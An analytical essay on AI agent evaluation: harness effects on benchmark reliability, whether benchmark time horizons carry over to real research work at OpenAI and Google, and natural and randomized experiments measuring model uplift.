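If the variance between models equals the variance of the interaction between models and harnesses, a study's reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks it uses. With four harnesses, the limit rises to 0.8. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator with money for more runs should therefore usually spend it on another harness.

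Running every model in every harness is expensive, so Bulut suggests that leaderboards run each new model in one reference harness and each new harness with a few strong models. They would also record the harness version and the number of attempts, and keep the result of every attempt. This creates enough overlap to estimate the model's and the harness's contributions without running every combination. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut estimated each model's effect from its runs in harnesses other than Terminus-2, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus-2. One reference harness therefore gives a good rough ranking when the models differ widely.

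The main objection to a standard harness is that it slows innovation. If only scores in the reference harness count, developers have little reason to invent better ways to manage context or recover from errors, and models that depend on newer methods look worse than they are. For example, CORE-Agent was a reasonable standard when the best agents solved about a fifth of CORE-Bench, but Opus 4.5 seemed able to solve less than half the tasks until someone outside the CORE-Bench team tried another harness. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection. They want developers to disclose their harnesses rather than all use the same one, and they regard a locked harness as one of two valid approaches, the other being crossed studies.

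A reference harness does little to hold back innovation if a leaderboard publishes two scores for each model, one in that harness and one in the best harness anyone has found. The first score gives a cleaner comparison of models, and the second shows what each model can do with better support. Evaluators would still have to replace the reference harness from time to time and run some older models in both the old and new ones, so that a change of harness isn't mistaken for progress in models.

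A company may also keep its harness private because it regards it as a trade secret. But without the code, other researchers can't tell what produced a score. The highest score for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, for example, was 81.8%, in a harness called ForgeCode. *Meta-Harness* reports a failed attempt to reproduce that score from ForgeCode's public code. The researchers suspect that the score depends on unpublished parts of the harness.

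## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to real work?

Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, a fresh environment and an automatic scorer. Work inside a company often has none of these, so agents could improve quickly on benchmarks and much less at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists these success rates:

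| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46% counts only tasks that the agent finished without anyone stepping in. Success on real work also improved rapidly, doubling in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripling on the longer ones, but it is still much lower than on METR's tasks. METR's November update reportedly gave recent models a 50% horizon of about a working week, while OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

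### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the method behind similar figures for January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify records of researchers' sessions with coding agents. The company sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, then calculated how often the coding agent succeeded and how often someone intervened. The graphs leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If the November figures used the same method, they differ from METR's in several ways.

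First, nobody timed a person doing the tasks. Even METR's experts often misjudge a task's length by a factor of several when they don't time it, and an AI classifier working from a transcript may do no better.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also change the success rate substantially. Suppose the classifier could not determine the outcome of a fifth of the tasks, and agents completed 46% of the others. The true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The remaining tasks also have clear results, which makes them more like benchmark tasks than the researchers' work as a whole is.

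The treatment of interventions probably makes agents look less useful than they are. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the success rate with help allowed was more than twice the rate without it. A researcher who answers one question and gets back an afternoon's worth of finished work has still saved time.

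### Different work, different success rates

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a trained model. The article describes the other 75% as failures, but if OpenAI measured these rates in the same way as the 46%, the agent completed some of those tasks after a person stepped in.

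With gaps this large, the overall success rate can rise because researchers delegate a different mix of work, even if the agents haven't improved. Suppose the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the rest. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated work to half, the overall rate rises from 30% to 52%. That rise is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported between March and October.

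The tasks researchers delegated changed during 2026. OpenAI's September report found notable growth in technical help and in monitoring, and researchers probably also learned which tasks were worth handing over. Both would raise the success rate. But the report also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower it. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human only partly corrects for these changes, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task are in the same group. The Rundown AI gives the change in tasks as the main caveat to the trend. OpenAI could correct for this change by calculating the October success rate with the March mix of tasks.

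Google's figures point the same way. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The other 12% or so is not a success rate, because a person may have steered a change that the agent would have got right anyway. A single code change may also take much less than two hours.

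### Are real horizons tens of times shorter?

Naam uses the data from OpenAI, and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time, and compares it with the length that benchmarks and forecasts imply. For the benchmarks, he takes scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and converts them into METR time horizons. For the forecasts, he uses *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario.

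| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best ECI score on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 for OpenAI and by 177 for Google gives internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Twelve minutes sounds very low for agents that complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's success rates roughly support it. METR's logistic formula can be applied to the two groups of tasks, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths:

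| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds for each doubling of task length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough, because a curve of this form always fits two points perfectly and the 80% horizon is far shorter than any of the tasks used to estimate it. But it suggests why Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, so the 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. The 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to the pace of METR's benchmark trend, so the slow growth that Naam describes is specific to the 80% level.

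The conversion from ECI scores is harder to defend, at least for the largest ratios. Zhao found that the 80% horizon is usually less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of more than 107 hours, or over two and a half working weeks. METR's November figure was about one week, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably at least two and a half times too high. The ratio of 33 is more plausible. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, that ratio implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% and a little over 26 hours at 50%, which is compatible with METR's result.

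A bigger problem is that the two datasets may measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the code, and in one comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI's September report describes its measure only as the "estimated time a human would take". If the classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the project, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold.

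Naam lists three objections to his argument: ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. The first is a good objection to the conversion, for the reasons above, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's success rates, which don't depend on ECI.

The second is hard to test. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic did report that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. A large lead seems unlikely, at least among public models, since Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of the ECI. In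 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including these two, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The third objection matters most at high success rates. Researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work, such as a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. If 15% of the tasks of every length are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Excluding the impossible tasks from the calculation above would raise the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 33. That would halve Naam's ratio but leave a large gap.

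A weaker version of his central claim therefore holds. Agents are much less dependable on real research tasks than one would expect from taking the hours in METR's horizons literally. The size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, mainly because nobody has timed the same people on both kinds of task.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Part of the gap comes from faults that benchmark scorers don't check for. A change to a program can pass every hidden test and still be badly organised, ignore the project's conventions or duplicate existing code. A maintainer who reads the whole change will notice these faults. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, mostly over code quality and conventions.

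Rejections on that scale would cut a time horizon by more than half. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, an agent that passed every test would have an acceptance rate of 50%. A real agent would fail some tests, so its rate would stay below 50% and it would have no 50% horizon. In practice, maintainers probably reject fewer of the very short changes, because there is less to get wrong in them, so the horizon would shrink but not disappear.

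But a rejected change is not always wasted. Reviewers often send back people's work too, and a complaint about style may take the agent only a minute to fix. The rejection rate is most informative when reported alongside the rate for human changes to the same projects and the time repairs take.

Some work has no tests to pass. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks of this kind, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

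Newsroom America links this weakness to training. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. This works well in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but much less well for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where the result may be unclear for months. Benchmarks with automatic scorers also favour work that software can check, so they measure progress where it is easiest, and their trend may not extend to the rest of a researcher's job.

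Two tasks are weak evidence for a general claim about judgement. To interpret the first, it would also help to know how often METR's researchers find their colleagues' designs useful, since most first ideas for a test are probably poor. But The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff also criticised the agents' research judgement, and that they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped produce some of the key insights, so this may be changing.

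### Why company data can't explain the gains

Even a perfectly measured rise in success at OpenAI would not show that better models caused it. Crossed designs can separate the model from the harness on a benchmark, but a company at work changes everything at once:

| Possible cause | What changed at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model | Researchers gained access to stronger models |
| Harness | OpenAI updated Codex, and in July restricted the system in which agents run training experiments |
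| Budget | Median use rose from over $600 per researcher per day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at public prices |
| Tasks | Researchers delegated longer and higher-level work, and more monitoring |
| Users | More than two-thirds of researchers came to run at least four agents at once at their daily peak |

Larger budgets alone could explain some of the improvement. AISI found that agents solve more tasks when they can use more tokens, and spending at OpenAI roughly quadrupled within about two months. Much of the increase probably went to more agents rather than longer runs, but we can't tell from the total.

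Agents may also have had better information to work with. A team that uses agents every day writes instructions, documents its code and builds tools for them, as the OpenAI team Lopopolo describes did. An old model might also do better with a year of such preparation. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the March model the October documentation and tools.

Users' skill at managing agents is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people at OpenAI seemed comfortable managing many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. If the majority learned from those few, success would have risen even without a new model.

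Access to a company's confidential data may not settle these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the published text. METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

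Asking people how much AI helps them has a similar weakness. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains that people change what they do when a tool makes some tasks faster, so the gain on their old tasks, the gain on their new tasks and the gain in value can differ widely. Suppose an analyst used to make two charts a week and now makes 30 with an agent that draws them ten times as fast. The speed-up is large on the new mix of tasks but small on the old one, and most of the extra charts may be worth very little.

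### When a government removed the model

A better test became possible on 12 June 2026, when an American export directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The cutoff lasted 19 days, and most of the model's users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated this as a natural experiment, because the model changed while the people and their projects stayed the same.

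Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 through Claude Code, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that entered the project within seven days. The analysis subtracted each developer's usual rate and any change that affected everyone on the same day. What remained was the difference that access to Fable 5 made:

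| Measure | Change with the stronger model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate, access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merge rate, per pull request that used Fable 5 | +2.7 points | −2.6 to +8.0 |
| Merge rate, five other Claude upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Pull requests merged per week, six other upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The second row is larger than the first because developers did not use Fable 5 for everything. After access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it.

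The results are evidence against a large effect on the number of changes developers finish, but the merge rate had little room to rise. The Fable 5 users already merged 92.7% of their pull requests before its release, so even a perfect model could add only about seven points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them did 95% of the merges, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Most merges took less than half an hour. The merge rate therefore mainly measures whether developers accept their own work, which is a much weaker test than a maintainer's review.

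Counting pull requests also ignores what is in them. A developer with a stronger model might attempt larger changes, write better code or work fewer hours without merging more pull requests per week. Hua's study found no detectable increase in the number of finished changes, so its title, which states that the models "Did Not Get More Work Done", is broader than the evidence.

### Assigning models at random

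Researchers can create such comparisons deliberately. In the pilot experiment behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible.

People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours. METR reports this as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

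The design rules out several explanations that remain possible with company data. Because the task is fixed, nobody can choose easier work for the agent. Because assignment is random, any difference in skill between the two groups is due to chance, and the confidence interval allows for it. If both groups also have the same harness and budget, the model is the only systematic difference between them.

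A speed-up of 1.8 measures how much sooner a given result was reached, not how much faster the final scripts ran. Work on such a task tends to bring large improvements early and small ones later. If the Opus 4.6 group made little progress after its fourth hour, a small advantage from Fable 5 would be enough to match that group's final result in about half the time. The speed-up is useful to someone who wants a particular result sooner, but it should be reported with the difference in results after the full eight hours.

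The pilot and Hua's study tested Fable 5 on different tasks and against different models, which could explain why they seem to disagree about it. METR compared it with Opus 4.6, which is older than the Opus 4.8 that Hua's developers fell back on. A merge rate of 93% also leaves little room for improvement, while a script can get faster with every extra idea from the model. A stronger model could easily help a lot with a hard optimisation problem and make no visible difference to a week of routine changes.

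The pilot can't show how much a model helps with research in general, because it used a single task whose result could be measured with a clock. Models have improved fastest on tasks of that kind. The same method would also work for tasks that require judgement. Participants could design an experiment or a test of AI systems with a randomly assigned model, and experts could rate the designs without knowing which model was used. Randomly assigning the harness as well would show whether a gain depends on a particular combination of model and harness.

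Trials of this kind become harder to run as people come to rely on AI. In February, METR (2026) found that its second study of developers' productivity was probably missing the most active users of AI, mainly because developers now expected more from the tools. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Some participants also said they chose different tasks when they had agents. Comparing two models should deter fewer people than comparing AI with no AI, because nobody has to give up agents altogether. A fixed task also prevents people from choosing work that suits the agent.
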